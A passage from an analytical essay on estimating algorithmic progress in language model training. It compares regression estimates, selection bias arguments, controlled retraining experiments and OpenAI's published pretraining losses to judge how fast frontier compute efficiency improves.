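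The starting score of 65.9 also doesn't match the model's results on the ten original benchmarks, which average 57.1 in LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*. Scher may have used the score of its successor, DeepSeek-V3.2. If so, the forecast compared a 65-point target with the compute of a model that scored about 57.

A sensible fix is to ask how little compute anyone would need to match V3.2-Exp itself. Its index score was 32.9 in April 2026, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek's V4 Flash, released that month, is clearly better and uses 13 billion parameters for each token (Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026)). At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining it would take 1.2×10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens, or 2.3×10^24 on 30 trillion. To hit Scher's central forecast, DeepSeek would have had to train it on only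 2.4 trillion tokens, far fewer than the 18 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. V4 Flash therefore probably cut the compute by a factor of 1.6 to 3, well short of both central forecasts. But because V4 Flash is better than V3.2-Exp, a smaller model may have matched V3.2-Exp with much less compute.

Epoch AI's index is a better measure because it places old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144, tied for 100th place among 242. The forecast depends on the least training compute used by any model that scores at least as high and is released by 29 September 2026.

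## Regression estimates and the bias from which models are sampled

A line fitted only to record-setting models rests on a few data points, whereas a regression uses every model in the sample. An analyst chooses a formula relating capability to training compute and release date, fits it to the data, and calculates how much extra compute would give the same gain as a year of better methods. But the analyst has to assume that the formula has the right shape and that one yearly rate of improvement applies to every developer. If leaders and followers improve at different rates, the regression still gives a single rate, which depends on which models are in the sample.

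### A scaling law with time terms

The best-known estimate, about 3× a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They gathered more than 400 language models that researchers had scored on three standard collections of text. About 231 of these, published between 2012 and 2023, had the loss, date, parameter count and amount of training text needed for the estimate.

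They began with a scaling law that DeepMind had published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite network and a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β control how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.

They then treated better methods as if they supplied extra parameters and extra text:

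N_eff = N × e^(n × t) and D_eff = D × e^(d × t)

t is the time in years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates of improvement. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so total efficiency improves by a factor of e^(n + d) a year.

The fit put d at about 0.9 and n at about 0.06, so each year's methods made a given amount of text worth 2.5 times as much and a given number of parameters worth 1.06 times as much, or about 2.6× together. The published median over many refits to resampled data is a halving of compute needs every 8.4 months, or a gain of 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.8× to 6.3×. The split between text and parameters is much less certain than the total, because n tended to rise in the refits when d fell.

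The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before reasoning models existed. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a similar median. Versions that let the exponents change over time, so that the efficiency gain depended on scale, predicted unseen models nearly as well as the preferred version. The data therefore can't rule out scale-dependent innovations. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate implies a gain of about 22,000×, but no gain observed in the sample reaches 10,000×.

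Another set of estimates came from fitting lines directly through models that matched an earlier model's performance. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.3 for DeepMind's Gopher and 1.7 for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval for the main estimate on updated data and got 1.5× to 64×, with the same central figure.

### The slope decides the rate

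Ho and colleagues (2025) derived their estimate of 6× a year from the formula C = k × ln(F) + b. Better methods raise b, which reduces compute needs each year by a factor of e^((yearly rise in b) / k). Because k is in the exponent, a small error in k has a large effect on the estimated rate.

They took k from the three Llama families because Meta trained each one with the same methods and data at several sizes, so a comparison within a family mostly shows the effect of compute. Using the average slope, they calculated b for every other model and measured how fast it had risen among non-distilled models at the frontier of capability. Other ways of choosing the slope gave very different results:

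| Source of the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring release dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |
| Least squares on all models, with release dates | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× |

(Rounding explains why the first two columns of numbers don't always reproduce the third exactly.)

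The slope in the top row is probably too steep, as Ho and colleagues say. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so an analyst who ignores release dates attributes some of the benefit of better methods to compute. The bottom row uses ordinary least squares to estimate k and the yearly rise in b together, minimizing squared errors over all the models. The 95% interval for the rate is 7× to 40×. The study doesn't list the slope for this fit, but a yearly rise of 0.37 and a rate of 20× imply a slope of about 0.12. With the average Llama slope, the same rise would give only 9× a year. The flatter slope accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 6× and 20× on a log scale.

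Ho and colleagues treat the 20× figure only as a rough check, since compute and methods improved together and least squares can't easily separate their effects. They are also suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope, which is much flatter than the other two for no reason they could find. Without it, their main estimate would have been 4× to 5×.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got a lower rate from partly the same models using a different measure of capability. They used the time horizon, the length of the software tasks (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, 1% more compute went with a horizon about 0.45% longer. They divided the horizon's overall growth by 0.45 to get the growth in effective compute, then subtracted the growth in actual compute. This left an efficiency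 gain of 3.5× a year, with an interval of about 2× to 37×. They advise caution because the 0.45 slope comes from only two families.

### Whitfill's objection

Taking the slope from within a family also avoids a problem that Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found in the 2024 study. Under that study's formula, all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some developers are ahead of others, and developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

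To show the effect, Whitfill simplified the scaling law by dropping E and the parameter term, then added a term ε for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for their date:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε

The yearly rate of improvement is r = β_year / β. The analyst can't observe ε and leaves it out, which doesn't bias the estimate if ε is unrelated to D. But if developers who train on more text also have better methods, the analyst attributes some of the benefit of those methods to the extra text, and the estimate of β is too high. Because training sets have also grown over time, overestimating the effect of text leaves too little of the improvement to attribute to better methods, and the estimate of β_year is too low. Both errors lower the estimate of r. If developers with less text have better methods, both errors reverse and the estimate of r is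 too high.

Whitfill's proof can be condensed into one line. Let g be the yearly growth in ln D, and let q be the amount by which ε rises, among models of the same date, for each unit increase in ln D. With a large enough sample,

estimated r = (r − q × g) / (1 + q)

The estimate is correct if q is zero, too low if q is positive, and too high if q is negative. This result requires that training sets have been growing, more text helps, methods have been improving, and q is above −1.

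Whitfill doesn't claim to know the sign of q. It could be positive because a company that is good at collecting a lot of text is probably good at other parts of training too. It could be negative because a company with better methods can release the leading model without using much text or compute, while a rival with worse methods has to make up for them with a much larger training run. Grok 3 and the more efficient Claude 3.7 Sonnet are an example of the second case.

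Weak evidence suggests that q is negative. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers whose models were ten times larger than others of the same period had efficiency factors 6.6 lower on average (the highest factor was about 61), but this difference was not statistically significant.

### How large the bias could be

Whitfill ran a simulation with the actual training-set sizes and dates from the 2024 study. The true rate of improvement in the use of text was 45% a year, and each model also got a random advantage or disadvantage in quality. With a correlation of +0.5 between quality and the logarithm of the training-set size, the regression gave an average of only 16.5% a year. With a correlation of −0.5, it gave 93%. (These are continuous growth rates, so 45% a year means multiplying by 1.57, 16.5% by 1.18 and 93% by 2.5.)

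The 93% is close to the 90% a year that the 2024 study found for text. A true rate half as high, combined with a moderate tendency for developers with less text to have better methods, could therefore have produced the published figure. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on the simulation's assumption about how much quality varies between developers.

By a rougher argument, the error could be much larger. Experiments that hold methods fixed and vary the amount of text and the size of the network give a β of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 regression gave 0.04. Since the growth rate is β_year divided by β, a β nine times too low would make the growth rate, though not the yearly multiple, nine times too high. If that error applied to the whole estimate, compute needs would halve every six years instead of every 8.4 months, and the yearly multiple would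 be about 1.12× instead of 2.7×.

Whitfill calls this a first pass and says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already suggested in their 2024 study that the range of their data might be one. About 80% of their models with known compute were trained with between 4×10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes. Their preferred formula also left out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, whereas the experiments estimated it separately. Omitting E could also explain a low exponent, but Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they included it.

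Selection may have inflated the estimate considerably, but Whitfill's result implies that it can't explain the whole difference in β. For β to appear as 0.04 when it is really 0.37, q would have to be about −0.89. The true rate would then be about 0.10 − 0.89 × g, which is negative if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year. They almost certainly grew faster than that between 2012 and 2023, so selection alone would imply that methods got worse, which nobody thinks happened.

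Anson Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 and 2025 studies, accepted the criticism in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho wrote that the assumption of equal quality is "clearly false" and called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still believes that compute needs fall severalfold each year, partly because different approaches give similarly high estimates of progress. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because nearly all the approaches use models that developers chose to train, and the same selection could affect several of them at once.

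### A sample of four models

An example with invented numbers shows how a regression can produce an estimate that matches neither the leader's rate nor the follower's. Suppose a model's score is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute plus the quality of its methods, so that one extra point of quality raises the score as much as using ten times the compute.

| Model | Log of compute | Score | Quality |
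|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, year 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Follower, year 0 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Leader, year 1 | 25.5 | 25.8 | 0.3 |
| Follower, year 1 | 23 | 24.3 | 1.3 |

The leader's quality rose by 0.3, equivalent to using twice the compute, and the follower's rose by 1.3, equivalent to using 20 times the compute. An analyst who sees only the compute and the scores fits one slope and one yearly improvement for all four models.

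The slope depends on comparisons within each year. In year 0, the leader has two orders of magnitude more compute and scores 2 points higher, a slope of 1. In year 1, it has 2.5 orders of magnitude more compute but scores only 1.5 points higher, a slope of 0.6. Least squares gives year 1 more weight because its compute gap is wider, so the estimated slope is 0.76.

Between the two years, the average score rose by 1.05 and the average log of compute by 0.25. At a slope of 0.76, the extra compute accounts for 0.19 of the rise in score. The other 0.86 must come from better methods, and dividing it by 0.76 gives 1.14 orders of magnitude of compute, or about 14× a year. This is seven times the leader's rate and well below the follower's.

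With the correct slope of 1, the analyst would have estimated 0.8 orders of magnitude, or 6.3×, which is the geometric mean of 2× and 20×. The rest of the 14× is Whitfill's bias, which arises because the model with less compute in year 1 has the better methods. (In the formula above, r is 0.8, g is 0.25 and q is −0.244, which again gives 1.14.) Even without this bias, the estimate would be more than three times the leader's rate.

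If the leader's quality had instead risen by 1.3 and the follower's by 0.3, the average would still be 6.3×, but the slope would be 1.24 and the estimated rate 3.9×. A forecaster who used 3.9× for the leader would underestimate its true rate of 20× by a factor of about five.

### Which models are missing and which are added

Real samples also change from year to year. Developers keep some compute figures secret, small models become more common, and analysts remove models they consider unsuitable. The following table shows the four-model sample with such changes made one at a time.

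| Change to the sample | Fitted slope | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 14× |
| Year 1 leader missing | 1.00 | 20× |
| Year 0 leader missing | 0.60 | 147× |
| A second follower added in year 1, identical to the first | 0.73 | 18× |
| Year 1 follower dropped as distilled | 1.00 | 2× |
| Year 1 follower's score raised by 0.3 through tuning | 0.68 | 32× |

Compute figures are missing mostly for proprietary leaders. If a recent leader is missing, the estimate moves toward the followers' rate. This raises the estimate in the example but would lower it if the leader had been improving faster than the followers. Omitting an early leader can distort the estimate more, because the analyst must then estimate the slope from the later models alone.

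Analysts can fill gaps in the data with outside guesses. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* did so for 16 of its 809 models, using estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Its broad conclusions held without those 16 models, so they don't seem to depend on the guesses, but this check doesn't address the bias from leading models that were never in the sample.

Adding small models in later years raises the estimate if small models have improved faster than large ones, and lowers it if they have improved more slowly. The 2024 study included at most three models from any one paper to keep a few papers with many models from dominating the result, but the sample as a whole could still shift toward small models. The main method of the 2025 study is less exposed to this bias because it measures the rise in b only among models at the frontier of capability, where small models rarely appear.

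Dropping distilled models should usually lower the estimate, because some of their efficiency comes from a teacher model. In the example, dropping the follower gives an estimate of exactly 2×, the same as the leader's. The 2025 study's estimate rose slightly instead, but the slope had also changed.

Tuning models for known tests raises the estimated rate if later models are tuned more. In the example, tuning adds 0.3 to the follower's score, equivalent to doubling its compute, but the estimated rate rises from 14× to 32×. The rate more than doubles because the higher score also flattens the fitted slope, so the analyst converts each point into more compute.

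In the 2025 study, Ho and colleagues looked for such tuning by comparing recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had publicly reported a score with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the benchmarks with reported scores. This difference could easily be chance, but at their slope of 0.168 it equals the gain from about doubling compute. The comparison also doesn't show whether tuning has increased over time, and only an increase would distort the yearly rate.

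Scher's direct estimates for MIRI share the problems of missing leaders and tuning, but they don't depend on a fitted slope between compute and capability.

### What would help

The most practical improvement is to estimate the slope from models that differ only in compute, then track leaders and followers separately. In the four-model example, an analyst who knew that the slope was 1 could subtract compute from each score and recover both the 2× and the 20×. The 2025 study comes close to this. Besides the 6× for the most capable models, it estimates 9× for the models with the best methods (the highest b) at each date, whatever their size. These estimates are consistent with the most efficient developers having improved faster than the leaders, but the ranges (1× to 50× and 3× to 40×) are too wide to confirm it. Both estimates also assume that a slope from Meta's models applies to other developers'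 models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce"* adds developer effects to its regression, giving each developer its own constant level of quality. This removes the bias if one company has always been more efficient than another by the same factor, but it doesn't help if their methods improve at different speeds. In the four-model example, developer effects would make the fitted slope −1, as if more compute made models worse, because the leader added compute while the follower improved faster.

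Whitfill also suggests finding an instrument, something that changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting the quality of its methods. A storm that delays a new data center might qualify. American limits on chip exports probably would not, since the chip shortage may have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Even with a good instrument, an analyst would need many such events, and few companies train leading models.

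Experiments can avoid this bias by training old and new methods at the same set of compute levels, so that quality and compute are unrelated. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call for more such experiments, including some that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. They also propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the new methods each group finds. This would measure how much the discovery of better methods depends on compute, which observational data can't show either. They concede that testing whether a method still helps at the frontier takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organizations have.

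## Outside attempts to isolate the frontier rate

Outsiders can't see the leading companies' experiments, so they have tried other ways to measure the frontier rate. Some compared released models trained with similar amounts of compute, some trained small models with both old and new methods, and others used statistics to separate the effect of compute from that of technique.

### Models with equal compute

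The fixed-compute comparison by Ho and colleagues covers 19 levels of training compute. Its median rise of 0.4 points a year corresponds to an annual efficiency gain of about 11× at their average slope of 0.168, but 7× with the steepest Llama slope (0.20) and 28× with the flattest (0.12).

At the leader's own budget, this comparison would give the frontier rate directly. Most of the 19 levels are far below that, and the results vary a lot from one level to another:

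| Training compute (FLOP) | Models in each group | Rise in points a year | Equivalent compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10^23 to 1.8×10^23 | 6–7 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 11× to 14,000× |
| 3.5×10^23 to 1.1×10^24 | 4–7 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.8× to 6× |
| 2.8×10^24 to 8.9×10^24 | 6–10 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 11× to 120× |
| 1.8×10^25 to 2.8×10^25 | 5–9 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.3× to 11× |
| 3.5×10^26 to 4.5×10^26 | 3 | 1.2 | 1,300× |

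Only the bottom row is close to the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, and its 1,300-fold improvement in methods in one year is implausible. The row covers two overlapping groups of three models, probably the same three in both. If the first model's training used compute badly and the last model's used it well, that alone could produce the result. The row above it has a more plausible estimate and includes more models, but their training used less than a tenth as much compute.

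A rough check is to subtract the part due to compute from the leaders' total progress. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Compute for notable models grew about 4.2× a year, which at the same slope adds 0.168 × ln 4.2 = 0.24 points. The other 0.31 points would come from better methods and data, and are equivalent to compute growth of about 6× a year. This agrees with the main regression by Ho and colleagues, as expected, because it uses the same slope. It also suggests that the median of 11× is somewhat high for the leaders.

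Distillation is one possible reason, since it can raise the best score at a small budget without helping the leader. The problem shrinks as the comparison approaches the leader's budget, where distillation gives no access to higher capabilities, as Epoch AI notes. Any distilled models left in the data would therefore affect the upper rows of the table most.

### Retraining old and new methods

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

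| Newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization (keeping the network's internal numbers in range) before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting parameters | 1.87× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function each unit applies | 1.17× |
| Newer schedule for the size of each parameter adjustment | under 1.05× |

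Most of these gains are smaller than the papers introducing the methods reported. They also overlap. Multiplying the gains from normalization, position encoding, the unit function and the schedule gives 3.43×, but when the researchers reversed all four changes at once, the model needed only 1.33× as much compute. An old component may work worse in a new design than in the one it was built for. Combining separately published improvements can therefore greatly overstate progress.

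The Transformer with all four older components improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so the gain from these changes was about the same at every scale tested. The advantage over LSTMs, by contrast, kept growing, and the study's two measurements of it fit

gain ≈ 26 × (compute / 3×10^16)^0.42

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the term "scale-dependent" for methods whose advantage grows with compute, and attributes many past improvements in pretraining loss to them. The MIT researchers found only two such methods with a strong effect.

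The second is a better division of compute between network size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow equally. With 100 times more compute, the DeepMind rule calls for 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text, while the OpenAI rule calls for roughly 30 times the parameters and only 3 times the text. The efficiency loss from following the OpenAI rule therefore grows with compute. The researchers calculated this loss from the DeepMind scaling law instead of training models to measure it. It stays below 10× for most of the range from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP.

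At 2×10^23 FLOP, which the study treats as the compute frontier in 2025, the extrapolated total gain over LSTMs is 21,400×. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla rebalancing for nearly 10×, which together make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else accounts for about 2.5×, including a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The researchers took that twofold figure from other studies.

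These totals use the LSTM as a fixed baseline. The frontier rate compares the leader's methods with those of a year earlier, and by 2023 the leaders had been using Transformers for years. The study's figures for 2023, when it puts the compute frontier at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, can be split roughly as follows:

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs, at 2017 compute | 91× |
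| Growth of that advantage as training compute rose from 2017 to 2023 | 8× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× |
| All other innovations included | 2.6× |

The product is about 7,000×, or 2.23× a year since 2012. The 8× in the second row came from using an existing method with more compute, so it doesn't count toward the frontier rate. After 2017, only the last two rows count, and together they give 9.6× in six years, or at most 1.5× a year. The Transformer provided nearly all of the remaining frontier gain in one step.

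The large totals depend on extrapolating across more than six orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to 2×10^23 FLOP. If the exponent were 0.32 instead of 0.42, the estimated advantage at 2×10^23 FLOP would fall by a factor of almost five. A revised version of the study lowers the total for 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×, with a range from 485× to 35,860× under different assumptions. The two scale-dependent innovations still make up 88% of the total. Even 2×10^23 FLOP is low for a frontier model in 2025, because the figure comes from a trend across all notable models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 19 times as much compute.

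The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning. Turning off dropout, a technique for preventing memorization, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and there is little published guidance on training large LSTMs. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper line for Transformers. A study of translation models found little difference, but some of its models combined LSTMs and Transformers.

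None of these experiments tested data or post-training. For data, the researchers relied on a published comparison in which most common web collections were within a factor of three of each other. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* fills part of this gap, and its estimate of 1.24× a year from newer recipes is consistent with the 1.5× limit above. Its combined rate for recipes and data is 1.57×, with a published error range of 1.49× to 1.65×, but its researchers think the true uncertainty about recipes is greater because they did limited tuning. Neither study covers reasoning training, which alone gave a gain of about 10× on some benchmarks.

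Experimenters can exclude distillation because they choose the training text. The MIT models learned from ordinary web pages, without a teacher model. The newer collections in the data experiment may include some chatbot-written text, and developers sometimes use a strong model to decide which pages to keep, so a small part of the data gain could come from larger models.

### Splitting performance into compute and technique

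*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers 809 models without reasoning training, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard. The researchers calculated compute as six operations per parameter per token and measured capability by the score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted for guessing. They then fitted

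ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the model term is whatever remains. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it to orders of magnitude of compute. The period term rose by 0.69, equivalent to a 7.5× increase in compute over about 19 months, or 3.5× a year. All of that rise came between the first and second of the study's three periods.

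To see whether the split differs between the frontier and smaller models, the researchers compared the best model from early in the sample with the best from late in the sample. They also compared an early model that scored at least 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer that met the same threshold.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
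|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Below the frontier, shared progress and developers' own techniques made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. The study's conclusion that scale drives progress at the frontier is based mainly on this comparison.

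The three technique terms in the frontier column add up to −0.3, which would mean that GPT-4.5 used its compute less than half as efficiently as Llama 2 had 19 months earlier. More likely, the study overestimates GPT-4.5's compute. It uses an outside guess of 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4×10^27, but ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute would be nearer 2×10^26, a twentieth of that. With the lower figure, compute would add 1.9 instead of 2.9, and technique would account for about 0.6, a gain of roughly 6×, or 3× a year.

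The researchers repeated the analysis without such guesses, using DeepSeek-V3 as the best late model, and again found that compute was the main factor. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives if all 671 billion parameters are counted. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a factor of 18 less. With that figure, compute explains only about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2. The published contributions for this comparison also don't add up to the change in score. V3's compute was modest and it may have learned from American models, so the remaining three-quarters doesn't measure frontier progress alone either.

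Distillation affects the right-hand column even more. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then training what was left to imitate the original. The study's compute figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 FLOP, covers only this last stage, on 94 billion tokens. It omits the compute used to train the larger model, from which Minitron inherited many of its parameters. The study's definition of secret sauce includes teacher models, so this omission isn't an error by its own standards. But the 50-fold reduction is a catch-up gain that depended on a larger model.

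An appendix casts further doubt on the contrast between large and small models. The researchers split 122 models from major developers in half by training compute and fitted each half separately. Converted into compute, shared progress was 1.7× in the smaller half, too little to distinguish from zero, and 51× in the larger half. This is the opposite of the main conclusion, but the 51× isn't reliable because the slope for large models was only 0.47, and dividing by such a flat slope inflates the result. At the full sample's slope of 0.79, the gain would be 10×. Errors in the compute figures for large models, such as the one for V3, tend to flatten the slope.

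The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1. The researchers report that adding them makes frontier progress depend less on scale, although scale remains the largest factor.

### Where the designs agree

Both sets of controlled experiments find that changes to the pretraining recipe since the Transformer have multiplied efficiency by little more than 1× to 1.5× a year. Comparisons of released models give higher rates, around 3× to 11× where the data are least flawed. Released models benefit from post-training, purchased data and sometimes a teacher model, which the experiments leave out. These could explain the gap, but nobody has tested how much each contributes at the scale of the leading developers.

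The studies reach different conclusions about who gains most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that the largest developers do, since scale-dependent methods yield larger gains with more compute, while the study of secret sauce finds the largest effects below the frontier. Both can be true, because the Transformer favoured developers with a lot of compute, and distillation favours those who want a small model and can use a larger one to train it.

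The studies agree more closely on whether the advantage of new methods still grows with compute. The Transformer with older components improved in parallel with the modern one as compute increased, and the secret-sauce study found no statistically significant change in the effect of compute between 2022 and 2025. But the second test was weak. Its central estimate was that the slope was about 25% steeper in 2025 than in 2022, which would make the efficiency gain more than five times larger at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^23.

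## What the leading companies' own figures show

A company with the most capable model has no stronger outside model to distill, so its successive models should show frontier gains with little catch-up mixed in. Unlike outsiders, the company also knows how much compute each model took. Leading companies rarely release such data, but in late 2026 Pachocki and Kaplan published pretraining losses for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, twelve days apart. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

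### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI's data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has fallen below 0.8 for recent models. The typical probability (geometric mean) assigned to the correct next token was therefore about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a log-perplexity of 0.761.

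Pachocki associates these small steps with large changes in ability. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that at about 0.76, a model began to solve mathematical problems that OpenAI's researchers had thought about for years. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With other fits, the decline is four to ten times faster in the second period than in the first, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

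GPT-4 accounts for most of the fall in loss before 2026, so even the slower line hides a plateau. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss, and that GPT-5.5 was close to GPT-4.5. OpenAI's best loss therefore barely changed between February 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out, and April 2026. In the first months of the steep line, OpenAI was only returning to a loss it had already reached, perhaps with less compute. Its best loss then fell by about 0.115 in seven months.

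### Possible causes of the 2026 drop

The most mundane explanation, from the forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that OpenAI could then put spare compute into larger runs. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for such a run, since outsiders estimate that the largest ones take three or four months. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

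If gw is right, 0.156 a year is a poor guide to the frontier rate, because some of the drop came from research done in earlier years and some from extra compute, which isn't an efficiency gain. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, a little less than twice as fast as METR's earlier line.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small, although thezvi, who quotes Ord, doubts that this explains the shape. The tokenizer could also distort the chart, because OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so a model that predicts the code as well as before has a loss about 0.05 higher. That is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.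 Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, its pretraining may have improved during the apparent plateau. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the drop in 2026, though.

Training data might have contributed to the gain. The test text is code, so a base model trained on a larger share of code could score better without predicting other text any better. Raschka (2026) mentions the proportion of code in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as an example of the fairly boring work that still yields gains in pretraining. AI may also have contributed directly, since Pachocki says it has begun to supply ideas for pretraining algorithms.

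### Converting loss into compute

To turn a fall in loss into a frontier gain, we need two more numbers: how much the loss falls when a developer uses ten times the compute with unchanged methods, and how much more compute the newer model actually took. With s for the first of these,

frontier gain in orders of magnitude = (fall in loss / s) − increase in training compute in orders of magnitude

OpenAI has published neither number, but s can be roughly estimated from GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and a loss about 0.034 lower. If OpenAI's methods also improved in the two years between those models, compute alone accounts for less than 0.034. If the new tokenizer raised the loss, compute may account for more. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.115 in about 21 months. The table shows the corresponding gain for s = 0.034 and two higher values.

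| Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Gain if both took the same compute | Gain if Astra took ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | 2,400× | 240× |
| 0.06 | 83× | 8.3× |
| 0.10 | 14× | 1.4× |

A gain of 2,400× in 21 months is hard to believe, so either 0.034 is too low or something other than general efficiency, such as more code in the training data, lowered the loss. The other cells range from almost no progress to a very high rate, and OpenAI's chart is compatible with all of them. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would supply both missing numbers if it also included several models trained with the same methods.

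### Where loss and the index disagree

Loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, as the example of GPT-4o and o3 shows. The gaps are wider between models further apart in time. The scores below come from Epoch AI. Scores in Anthropic's internal version of the index differ by a point or two.

| Models with nearly the same loss | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 126 and 153 |
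| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 138 and 159 |

OpenAI's models gained 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its frontier hardly moved when measured by loss. thezvi concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning. Kaplan sees the same pattern but still values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

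In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but its index scores did not accelerate as much. The scores rose by 10.6 points in the year from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.2. They then rose by 7.8 points in the seven months to GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), or about 13 points a year. The published error ranges for these scores are several points wide, so even this modest acceleration may not be real. METR's capability index shows no break in the trend either.

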